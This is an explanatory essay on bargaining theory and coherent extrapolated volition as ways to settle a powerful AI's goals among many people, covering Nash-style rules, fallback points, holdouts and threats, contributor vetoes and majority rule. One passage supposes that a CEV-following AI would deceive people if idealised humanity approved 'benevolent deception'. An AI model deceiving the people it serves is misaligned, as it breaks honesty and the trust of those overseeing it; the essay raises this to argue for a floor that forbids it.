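# Bargaining over an AI's goals: how a first agreement fixes the outcome, and how to stop small groups from holding others to ransom

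## The bargaining problem and how it applies to an AI's goals

In game theory, a bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. For example, a union and an employer both lose from a strike but disagree about wages. Bargaining theory studies which agreement such parties will reach or ought to reach. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form in 1950, and most later work keeps his set-up and changes one or two of his assumptions.

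The same problem comes up for anyone who designs an AI system to act for more than one person. The people it serves want different things, and whatever it does will suit some of them better than others. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task for theorists is to find a fair process for deciding which values go into the system, rather than to find the true moral theory and write it in. He adds that training a system on human behaviour does not avoid the choice, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour counts.

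A bargaining rule is one candidate for such a process. It takes what each person wants and what happens if there is no agreement, and selects a single course of action. Some rules let a majority take everything, while others let one stubborn person extract concessions from everybody else. Which of these happens depends on details that look technical at first, so the definitions need some care.

### Utility functions, and why nobody can simply add them

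A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. In bargaining theory the numbers also represent preferences between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin between A and C, B's number lies halfway between A's and C's. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this construction from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its limitation is that the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b.

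This is a problem for the obvious proposal, which is to have the AI maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. The forum post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example with three possible states of the world, X, Y and Z. One person's utilities for them are 0, 1 and 3, and another's are 0, 2000 and 1000. Y has a higher total than Z, 2001 to 1003. Dividing the second person's utilities by a thousand doesn't change her preferences, but Z then has the higher total, 4 to 3. The result depends on the choice of unit, which neither person's preferences determine.

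Harsanyi (2008), an economist who defended utilitarianism, argues in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this is not fatal. People constantly compare how much others would enjoy things, as when a man with a spare concert ticket wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. Harsanyi points out that adding up utilities requires a common unit, so that differences in utility can be compared between people, but not a common zero. He supposes that psychological laws connect a person's make-up and circumstances to the satisfaction the person gets. Since we know those laws badly, we will make mistakes, especially about people whose culture is far from our own, but he thinks a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He does allow that some comparisons may be beyond us, such as those involving the enjoyment that devotees claim to get from a very esoteric kind of abstract art.

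That concession matters little when the question is who gets a ticket. It matters more when an AI serves millions of people, because the deepest disagreements about its goals would probably be between people of different cultures and religions, where Harsanyi expects the largest errors.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, suggests that bargaining itself makes differences in utility comparable between people, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. On this view, no one needs to compare utilities before the bargaining starts.

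### A two-person example

Suppose an AI acts for two people, Ada and Ben. The feasible set is the collection of all pairs of utilities that the AI could bring about, gambles included. If it devotes itself entirely to Ada, the result is 10 for her and 0 for Ben, or (10, 0) for short. If it devotes itself to Ben, the result is (0, 4). It can also compromise or toss a weighted coin, and the best it can do then lies on the straight line between those two points, where u₁/10 + u₂/4 = 1. (These numbers, and the variations on them below, are illustrations and come from no study.)

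A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, such as moving from (3, 2) to (5, 2). An outcome is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. Here, the Pareto optimal outcomes are the points on the line. There are infinitely many, from everything for Ada to everything for Ben, so Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't determine how much each of them gets.

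The last part of the problem is the fallback point, the utilities each party gets if there is no agreement. Other writers call it the disagreement point, the threat point or the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses that any one party can bring about the fallback alone by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent. For Ada and Ben, the fallback point is (0, 0) to begin with.

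The fallback for a powerful AI is much less clear. Perhaps nobody builds it and life goes on as before, or the strongest group builds it alone. The designers could also stipulate an artificial fallback, such as a lottery whose winner makes all the decisions.

### Nash's solution

Nash did not try to model offers and counter-offers. He wrote down properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only one rule has them all. In Kıbrıs's statement there are four axioms:

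- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the fallback look the same from every party's position, every party gets the same utility.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or unit of someone's utility function changes the numbers accordingly but leaves the actual outcome alone.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes drop out of the feasible set, and the outcome the rule had picked is still there, the rule picks it again. Nash's followers often call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

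In his own paper Nash lists only three of these as assumptions about the solution, because he builds scale invariance into the set-up.

The rule that follows is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. With fallback (d₁, d₂), that is

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

taken over the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback. With more parties there are more factors in the product. On the line between Ada and Ben, u₂ = 4 − 0.4u₁, so the product is u₁(4 − 0.4u₁), which peaks at u₁ = 5. The Nash solution is (5, 2).

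The axioms give the same answer without calculus. If we measure Ada's utility in units of 5 and Ben's in units of 2, the line becomes v₁ + v₂ = 2, which is symmetric between them. Symmetry and Pareto optimality therefore give (1, 1), which scale invariance converts back to (5, 2). Nash's general proof extends this to curved frontiers. He rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1), shows that the whole feasible set must then lie on or below the line v₁ + v₂ = 2, and encloses it in a larger symmetric set whose solution has to be (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the feasible set.

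The rescaling also helps show what the rule does. In the new units, Ada and Ben gain equally, and no other outcome has a higher total. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the fact, which he credits to Harsanyi, that such units always exist for two parties, at least when the frontier has no flat stretches. So the Nash rule sets an exchange rate between Ada's utility and Ben's, much as Shapley's remark would suggest, without anyone having to compare their feelings. But the rate depends on what each could get and what each has to fall back on, not on need, so the answer could still be (5, 2) even if Ben were starving and Ada were only bored.

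Suppose instead that without an agreement Ada would get 4 and Ben would still get 0. On a straight frontier, the Nash rule gives each party their fallback plus half of the most they could gain without pushing the other below their fallback. Ada could rise from 4 to 10, so she gets 7. Ben could rise from 0 to 2.4, so he gets 1.2. The solution moves from (5, 2) to (7, 1.2), even though what the AI can do and what both people want have not changed. Anyone who can influence the fallback can therefore indirectly influence the AI's goal.

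Attitudes to risk also affect the result, because they are built into the utility numbers. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants to be high. When neither side minds risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff at one half. When the candidate is averse to risk and the Union is not, the tariff drops to one third. In two-party problems of this kind, a party does better under the Nash rule when the other side is more averse to risk. An AI that applied the rule would on average favour people who are more willing to take risks, and it is hard to see why that would be fair.

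The number of people who share a preference also affects the result, though not overwhelmingly. If four people share Ada's preferences and one has Ben's, Ada's gain enters the product four times and the result is (8, 0.8). Kıbrıs describes a family of weighted Nash rules that apply the same weighting with exponents. These rules satisfy every axiom except symmetry, and he interprets the exponents as bargaining power.

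### Rules that change an axiom

Contraction independence is the most criticized axiom. Suppose Ben can never get more than 2, perhaps because the few things he wants run out. The Nash solution stays at (5, 2), since that outcome is still available. Ben now gets his maximum, while Ada gets half of hers.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that responds to this. It picks the Pareto-optimal outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Without the ceiling, Ada's largest gain is 10 and Ben's is 4, and the rule picks (5, 2), as Nash's does. With the ceiling, the largest gains are 10 and 2, and the rule gives each party two thirds of its largest gain, which is (6.67, 1.33).

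Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom. If the feasible set grows, and the most that the other parties could hope for stays the same, then a party should not end up with less. The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose the AI discovers a compromise worth (5, 3) to Ada and Ben, so that the frontier now runs from (10, 0) through (5, 3) to (0, 4), and the Nash solution is (5, 3). Then it discovers another compromise worth (8, 2.2). The most that Ada and Ben could each hope for is still 10 and 4, and every old option is still open, but the Nash solution moves to (8, 2.2) and Ben is worse off. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the same discovery benefits both, moving the solution from (6, 2.4) to (6.5, 2.6).

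Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, remarks that contraction independence is particularly appropriate when an arbitrator proposes the solution. It fits less well when the parties bargain for themselves, because options that nobody ends up choosing can still give someone leverage. An AI acting for a group is more like an arbitrator, which counts somewhat in favour of Nash's rule. This does not seem decisive, though, because an arbitrator might well think it relevant that Ben is getting all he could possibly get.

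*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the same gain over the fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. For Ada and Ben this is about 2.86 each. The rule has a stronger monotonicity property than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because no one ever loses when the feasible set grows, even if the most that others could hope to get changes. However, it is not scale invariant. If Ben's utility numbers are multiplied by ten, equal gains become 8 each, so Ben's gain falls to 0.8 in the old units even though his preferences are the same. The rule can also be wasteful. If Ben can gain at most 2, it stops at (2, 2), although Ada could have 5 without Ben getting any less.

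The remaining candidate is the weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility by a fixed weight and maximises the total. With equal weights it gives (10, 0). Because the frontier is straight, Ada gets everything if Ben's weight is less than 2.5 times hers, and Ben gets everything if it is more. At exactly 2.5 times, all outcomes on the line tie. A curved frontier would allow compromises, but the weighted sum generally tends to give resources to whoever converts them into the most weighted utility.

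In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on cooperation between learning agents, Baumann (2022) notes that theorists do not usually count the sum as a bargaining solution, because it can violate individual rationality by leaving someone worse off than no agreement would. If Ben would have 1 without a deal, the equally weighted sum still gives him 0. This is a serious defect if Ben has to consent. But a rule that ignores the fallback gives nobody a reason to tamper with the fallback. The sum can also be defended without appealing to bargaining, since Harsanyi derives it in a theorem from conditions on rational choice.

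The table gives the results of each rule for Ada and Ben, always in the original units.

| Rule | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (4, 0) | Ben's ceiling is 2 | Ben's numbers multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 2) | (7, 1.2) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5, 2) | (7, 1.2) | (6.67, 1.33) | (5, 2) |
| Egalitarian | (2.86, 2.86) | (5.71, 1.71) | (2, 2) | (8, 0.8) |
| Equally weighted sum | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 4) |

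The last column shows which rules need comparable utilities. Rachmilevitch makes the same distinction: the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat the scale of each person's utilities as arbitrary, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions assume that utilities can be compared across people. He also reports that, for two parties, the Nash rule always gives each of them at least the smaller of what they would get under the egalitarian rule and under the utilitarian rule. No scale-invariant rule can guarantee this for three or more parties, so designers who refuse to compare people's utilities can offer the guarantee only to pairs.

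### Bargaining among people and bargaining inside the AI

"Bargaining over an AI's goals" can mean a negotiation among real parties, such as governments, companies or voters' representatives, before anyone builds the system. It can also mean a calculation in which the AI or its designers estimate what each person wants, apply a rule to those estimates, and act on the result as though the people had agreed to it.

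Kıbrıs similarly distinguishes between reading any bargaining rule as a description of how negotiations turn out and reading it as a prescription that an arbitrator might give. Nash meant his rule as a description, though of very idealised negotiators. He assumed they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes, and real parties are none of these.

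They also differ in patience. In a standard model of haggling by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and each prefers to settle sooner. Vartiainen derives the outcome for two people who divide a fixed quantity, with utility proportional to their shares. As the time between offers shrinks, the first person's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two discount the future. If they are equally patient, each gets half, which is the Nash solution. If Ada's rate is three times Ben's, she gets a quarter and he gets three quarters, so the outcome in the running example would be (2.5, 3).

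Ada may be in a hurry because she is poor, and in a real negotiation that would get her a worse deal. A simulated negotiation doesn't have to reproduce that disadvantage. Its designers could give everyone the same patience, or leave time out and apply the Nash formula directly. But they would then be deciding which features of real bargaining should count, rather than predicting what Ada and Ben would agree to.

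Bargaining outcomes are harder to predict with more than two parties. Vartiainen shows that when three or more people must agree unanimously, and can base their behaviour on what has happened so far, any division can be an equilibrium. So there is no single agreement that a large group of rational people "would reach" for an AI to reproduce. A simulated bargain among thousands therefore has to be justified by the fairness of its rule, not by how accurately the rule predicts what people would agree to.

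In real talks, the fallback is whatever the parties would actually do if someone walked out, and they may be wrong about it, whereas in a simulation the designers specify it. A government that dislikes a draft agreement can veto it by leaving and building a rival system, but a simulated party's veto is only a term in a formula. The real person that party represents may never have heard of the procedure and may reject the result. So even after a simulated bargain, real people must at some point agree to let the AI apply this rule, with this fallback, to these parties.

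### Holdouts, threats and spoilers

Small groups can use a bargaining procedure against everyone else in several ways. These work differently and need different remedies, though people tend to call them all blackmail.

A holdout withholds consent in order to gain concessions. If a hundred countries are negotiating a charter for a shared AI and all of them must sign, a country that prefers the charter to having none could still refuse to sign until the others double its share. It does nothing to harm them. Its power comes entirely from the unanimity rule, which lets any country block the charter, and that power would disappear if ninety-nine signatures were enough.

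A threat is a commitment to harm others unless they concede, made to get the concession. Suppose Ben announces that if there is no agreement he will wreck Ada's power station, at some cost to himself, and that this moves the fallback from (0, 0) to (−6, −1). The Nash solution then moves from (5, 2) to (3.25, 2.7). Ben gains by promising to do something that would hurt him, and he never has to do it if the others give in. Nash's first paper excludes such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to include threats. Abolishing the veto does not help much, since Ben can wreck the power station whether or not anybody needs his consent.

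A spoiler wants others to be harmed for its own sake. A sect might believe that unbelievers ought to suffer and want the AI to make them suffer, whatever concessions they offer. The problem here is in the utility function itself. All the rules above depend only on the utilities of the feasible outcomes and the fallback, which Kıbrıs notes as a point of criticism, so they treat a wish for someone's suffering the same way as a wish for food. If the sect also wants other things, the rest may be able to win its agreement by offering those instead. In the extreme case, the sect's utility rises exactly as everyone else's falls, so no outcome is better for both sides than the fallback. Nash's theory doesn't apply then, because it covers only cases where both sides could gain, and if the sect has a veto, everyone stays at the fallback.

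One way to tell them apart is to ask what each party would do if nobody could ever respond to it. The holdout would sign, because it likes the charter. Ben would leave the power station alone. The sect would want the suffering just as much. But this is a thought experiment, and an AI could not easily test real people this way. A clever threatener would also try to pass for a spoiler, so that it could present its threat as a sincere preference and ask the AI to respect it.

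## Coherent extrapolated volition: agreeing on a procedure before its result is known

Nash's rule and its rivals take people's preferences as they are, including preferences that rest on a mistake or on hatred. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed instead that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on those wishes where they agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. It can also serve as a first bargain, because people who disagree about the outcome might still agree to let this procedure settle it.

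### What the AI would work out

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B.

Harder cases need more extrapolation. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a restatement last updated in 2023, lists three directions for it: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge (with, to some degree, more self-control). The 2004 version also considers how people would influence each other as they grew wiser, and their wish to be better people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself he is protecting others. He really hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies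 killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

If extrapolation worked like this for everyone, there might be fewer spoilers. A sect that wants unbelievers to suffer may want it only because of a false belief. But more thought can also lead people to worse goals. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he thought about it so carefully. One case is weak evidence about what other people would conclude, and Baum leaves open whether such cases are typical.

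The AI acts for a whole population only where people's extrapolated volitions cohere. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would want to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent the first and leave people to choose their own toppings. Coherence also depends on how strongly people want things. In the 2004 version, a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.

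Yudkowsky gives two reasons to hope for agreement. He argues that many disagreements come from factual errors, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he has no evidence that the agreement would extend to contested questions, and he allows that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should stop. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that helps people flourish, takes many actors with different goals as its target and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

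### Agreeing while nobody knows the answer

One main purpose of CEV, according to the restatement, is to give people who disagree about particular questions something they can agree on. Yudkowsky imagines two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to programming the other's figure into an AI, and neither would like a compromise. But they might agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability, even though they expect different answers from it.

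Moral disagreement may persist, because Alice and Bob might want different things even after learning everything relevant. Yudkowsky accepts this, but his second argument doesn't depend on their converging. Suppose Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support an AI that follows her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. She would have to convince them that her volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is, which is hard to do before anyone has computed these volitions. Extrapolating everybody's volition is then the obvious compromise. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out.

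In 2004 Yudkowsky tried the argument on an extreme case. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to worry about their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building one. He would ignore an instruction to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice he could accept. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and to include the whole world because he would never agree to include only Muslims. By their own reasoning, they should follow that advice themselves.

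This removes one reason to fight, but the parties could still fight over the details of the procedure. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so Yudkowsky expects the terrorists to ask for an extrapolation that goes far enough that, they believe, everyone else would see the truth of Islam. Someone who feared that result would presumably ask for a shorter one. Neither side knows what the procedure will produce, but both can guess how each setting would affect the result.

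People also have to remain ignorant of the result. Yudkowsky notes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals the answer. If Alice learns that the procedure favours Bob, she again has a motive to fight. Yudkowsky suggests setting up commitments or checks in advance so that whoever later builds the AI still follows the agreement, but he doesn't say what these would be. They would need to last some time, since he no longer recommends CEV for the first advanced AI. He proposes agreeing on it now for a second one, to be built after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

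The utilitarian critique *CEV* predicts that the proposal will almost certainly never be carried out, because power politics, economics and Darwinian selection, not moral philosophers, decide what happens in the world. This suggests that a first agreement has to appeal to people who think they could win without one, though it doesn't show that the procedure is unfair.

### The ancient Greeks

Yudkowsky argues against writing the values we consider good directly into the AI. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, he says, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and we would now regard the result as a disaster. Our descendants might think the same of any values we wrote in today.

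To solve this, Yudkowsky argues, the Greeks needed a test for which changes in values count as progress. He proposes counting changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. A thoughtful Greek could have accepted this test without knowing where it would lead. Letting the AI's values drift would not have worked, because not every change is an improvement. Nor could the Greeks have told the AI to adopt whatever people would believe a thousand years later, because the AI would itself influence those beliefs, and without its help people might have damaged their own minds by then.

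Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to minority rights. When a correspondent worried in 2004 that a majority of extrapolated volitions could coerce a minority, Yudkowsky refused to build in a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the system's successor would contain a bill of rights, chosen by humanity's extrapolated volition rather than by him.

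*Position* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs them. An AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, but the floor would forbid it. The Greeks could perhaps have accepted such a floor too, so their example seems to count mainly against fixing an AI's final goals in advance, and much less against fixing limits on how it pursues them.

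The Greeks would also have had to decide whether to look at the result before letting the AI act on it. They might have been horrified to see no glorious deaths and overridden it, but without looking they might have missed a programming error that turned their world into paperclips. One compromise in the restatement is to have a single person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing more.

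The 2004 essay calls this person the Last Judge and warns that the job would be hard, because the judge would have to distinguish a catastrophe from culture shock. Even a good future would contain something that horrifies us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most people in 1800, including many abolitionists.

### Who counts, and how much

Designers also have to choose whose volition to extrapolate. Yudkowsky proposes including all living humans, with equal weight. Baum objects that no such choice is neutral. Designers have to decide who has standing (whose views count), how to measure those views, and how to combine them, and different decisions can produce very different AIs. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because what it decides depends on how they set it up. Baum compares this to deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and other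 countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Yudkowsky allowed for later changes. He described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that can rewrite itself, and suggested that the majority could decide in the next round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. But only humans would make that decision. The restatement defends "people who are still alive" as a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. Ancient Greeks who drew their boundary around the political process would have left out women and slaves, who would have had to hope that the extrapolated citizens let them in.

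The restatement gives three main reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- If we ought to care about animals, our extrapolated volitions will do so anyway, whereas building them in would make a possible mistake permanent.
- Animals might have extrapolated wishes that we would regret having included.
- Some people don't care about animals, and it seems fair for those who do to spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

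Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons would equally justify the project's contributors in leaving out the rest of humanity, so his case depends mostly on the third. He supports it by pointing out that animals don't sponsor the project or get angry when someone tries to take over the world without them. He makes much the same point about the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who cannot complain about being left out.

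Young children and uncontacted tribes can't complain either, yet he includes them. He gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems worse to him than ignoring the dead, these people will live in the future that the AI creates, their relatives might object, and including them keeps the boundary simple. These are decent reasons, but they fit poorly with the reasons for excluding animals, since many animals will live in that future too. The list seems to combine a moral idea, that everyone affected should have a say, with a political one, that the agreement should satisfy whoever could disrupt it.

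The result depends heavily on who has standing. Baum notes that future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and that AIs with standing could copy themselves until they outvoted everyone else. Baum (2024) later warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate society's aggregate values to bias an AI. According to a summary of the paper by his institute, GCRI, standing, measurement and aggregation can all be manipulated. Not knowing the procedure's result therefore gives limited protection, since a group that knows the counting rule can try to increase its count.

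### Why the powerful might refuse

Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, has a copy of the restatement titled *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. An unsigned reply printed on that page illustrates the political point with several people who each propose a different list. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weights based on current influence. Dennis would include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn would include future generations. According to the reply, it is doubtful that any of these is a strong Schelling point.

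It then considers how equal weights would affect cooperation. If the aim is to avoid a conflict over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by defecting. Under equal weights, many of the people whose cooperation matters most would gain by defecting, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Someone who now controls a large AI company, for example, would have about one eight-billionth of the say.

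Equal weights may leave some parties below their fallback, which is the same weakness the equally weighted sum had for Ben. Weights based on current power would reduce this problem but preserve whatever injustice produced that power.

According to the reply on Arbital, a powerful AI might create so much wealth that even a tiny share would satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and more wealth does not let one group keep all wilderness untouched while another settles it. A commenter answering the critic refers him to the sections on who counts and on selfish majorities, but doubts that they will satisfy him. Neither section explains why someone who could win by force would settle for an equal share.

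### The selfish majority

Even people who accept equal weights in principle might regret them if most of humanity turned out to be fundamentally selfish. In the 2004 version of this worry, 20% of people care about fairness and 80% do not. The majority would not vote for its own suffering, but it might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, because this would not harm the majority. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". CEV can rewrite itself, which protects later generations from the first designers' mistakes, but an early majority might also use this ability to remove the other 20% from the procedure.

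The restatement, which calls this the "selfish bastards" problem, raises the majority to 90%. These people want a world where they have rights and may own and hurt artificial people. Giving weight to strong preferences sometimes helps, since a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could outweigh many who gain little from it. But Yudkowsky stipulates that this majority gains so much from absolute power over its victims that the minority's objection does not prevail, even if the volitions bargain in a kind of parliament. He criticised the parliamentary version's fallback in a 2023 note.

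In that case, he says, the people who control the project lose their usual reasons to give up control. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The majority never supported the project, so the contributors wouldn't be betraying supporters. And the contributors can't claim to be deferring to a wiser judgement, because, by assumption, they would still reject that judgement after every improvement to their own thinking.

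The artificial people have no vote, because they do not yet exist when the AI draws up its list. Extending the list would not obviously solve the problem, since the designers would need to guess how many such people to count and what they would want. Yudkowsky instead suggests a check by the project's contributors, in three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition as though no check existed. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that worry.
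2. The AI extrapolates the contributors' volition, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks it for a yes or no on the result. It can't request changes. If the answer is yes, the AI carries out everyone's volition.
3. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time discarding the parts of people that would act alone and without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' volition votes on this reduced version too. If the answer is yes, the AI carries it out. Otherwise it shuts down safely, and people think again or follow some other plan agreed in advance.

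If the selfish majority thinks that the strong may act alone, it can't consistently object when the contributors do so in the third stage. But the filter removes only callousness, so other dangerous wishes may remain. Someone who would forcibly convert the whole world for its own good seems to care about others and could well get through.

### Protection for a minority, or a veto for a small group

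Removing strategic thinking matters because the contributors could otherwise become holdouts, using their veto to get a better outcome for themselves. Suppose that everyone's volition would produce a world worth 2 to the contributors, the reduced version would produce one worth 9, and shutdown is worth 5. Any world worth less than 0 is too horrible to allow. The first world is acceptable when judged by itself, but contributors who thought strategically would reject it to get the second. If the majority foresaw this, it would have to offer them a world worth at least 9 to avoid a veto, so the contributors would gain from the check without using it.

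Yudkowsky tries to prevent both steps. The AI removes the majority's worry about the check, so the majority makes no concessions. It also removes the contributors' thoughts about whether the reduced version or a fresh start would suit them better, leaving only the question of whether the result is too horrible in some absolute sense. If this works, the contributors can block a catastrophe but can't demand concessions in return for their consent.

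It isn't clear that this could work. People usually judge whether something is acceptable partly by comparing it with the alternatives, and a mind that ignored them might not be a recognisable extrapolation of anyone. The removal also applies only to the simulated contributors, so a real funder can still threaten to leave while the designers are choosing the rules.

The check protects the contributors and anyone their extrapolated volition cares about enough, such as the artificial people, but not minorities in general. If the majority planned to mistreat a small religious group and most contributors agreed, both votes could go against that group. A small minority of contributors might not be safe either, since Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the contributors' volitions combine into a single yes or no.

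The group with the veto could also be very small. If one investor paid for most of the project and the AI measured contributions by results, that investor's volition could dominate the vote. Yudkowsky also mentions measuring each person's contribution as a fraction of what they could have done, which would give a poor volunteer more weight relative to a billionaire. Whoever chooses between these measures strongly influences who holds the veto.

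Yudkowsky defended a similar power in 2004, when he wrote that programmers may have off switches but not steering wheels, meaning that they could refuse to run an outcome but not adjust it. He allowed them perhaps three attempts with different starting procedures and calculated that this would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the logarithm of 3 to base 2). The later check also has three possible results: everyone's volition, the reduced version, or shutdown. Counting bits measures how many options the contributors have, but not how much depends on their choice. In the 90% case, rejecting the first plan could transfer control of the future from nine tenths of humanity to one tenth.

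He justifies the veto by arguing that nobody should have to let others use their own power against them. If the contributors would regret building the AI, fairness does not oblige them to run it. This seems reasonable as a right to stop work on a project. But the AI would also affect people who never joined the project, and a small country that foresaw that the result would destroy it would have no veto. Designers could give every such group a veto, but then any one of them could shut the project down.

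## Majority rule and unanimity

Giving every affected group a veto over the AI means decisions must be unanimous, while giving nobody a veto usually means the majority decides. Both rules appeal to designers who don't want to compare one person's utility with another's, because people only have to say which of two outcomes they prefer. But majority rule lets 51% of the people take everything, and a unanimity requirement lets one person block any decision.

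### A majority that barely cares

Voting theorists often judge a voting rule by the Condorcet criterion, which requires the rule to choose the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Choosing anything else would overrule the majority who prefer that option, called the Condorcet winner. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

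In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that satisfies this criterion and acts on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. Suppose that 51% of them agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI has to bring it about. Cederborg also considers a version in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes. This doesn't help the minority, because the majority votes for a lottery that always gives its preferred outcome.

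Under majority rule, the strength of people's feelings doesn't affect the result. Suppose 51 people in a group of 100 vote to persecute the other 49. Each of the 51 gains 1 and each of the 49 loses 1,000, in comparable units. The total falls by 48,949, but the vote is still 51 to 49. Nash's rule would reject this outcome if the 49 would be better off with no agreement, but majority rule has no fallback point to protect them.

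Democracies use majority voting all the time without such results. Cederborg attributes this to the setting in which people vote. Voters elect people to limited offices, surrounded by formal and informal checks, and nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without losing or risking anything. Courts may strike down the law, officials may refuse to enforce it, and the victims may fight. If each member of the majority would gain 1 from the persecution but saw a 1% chance of a civil war in which he would lose 500, his expected loss would be 5, and he would vote against it. A sufficiently powerful AI would not need officials, and resistance would not threaten it, so the expected loss would drop to zero and the majority would vote for the persecution even if they wanted it only mildly.

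Ordinary majorities also tend to break up. A group that loses one vote can offer some of the winners better terms on another question, and in Cederborg's example it would need to win over only two people in every hundred. This wouldn't work on his majority, because its members agree about everything. He gives no estimate of how likely such a bloc is, and one so large seems improbable today. But he suggests that extrapolation might make blocs more common, especially if many people turn out to value sharing the majority's values. A lottery over who decides would give even a united majority a reason to compromise, since it might lose.

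### An AI that may make nobody worse off

The opposite approach would let the AI make only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. People's representatives would bargain over which improvement it makes. No majority could have the AI torture a minority, because that would leave the minority worse off.

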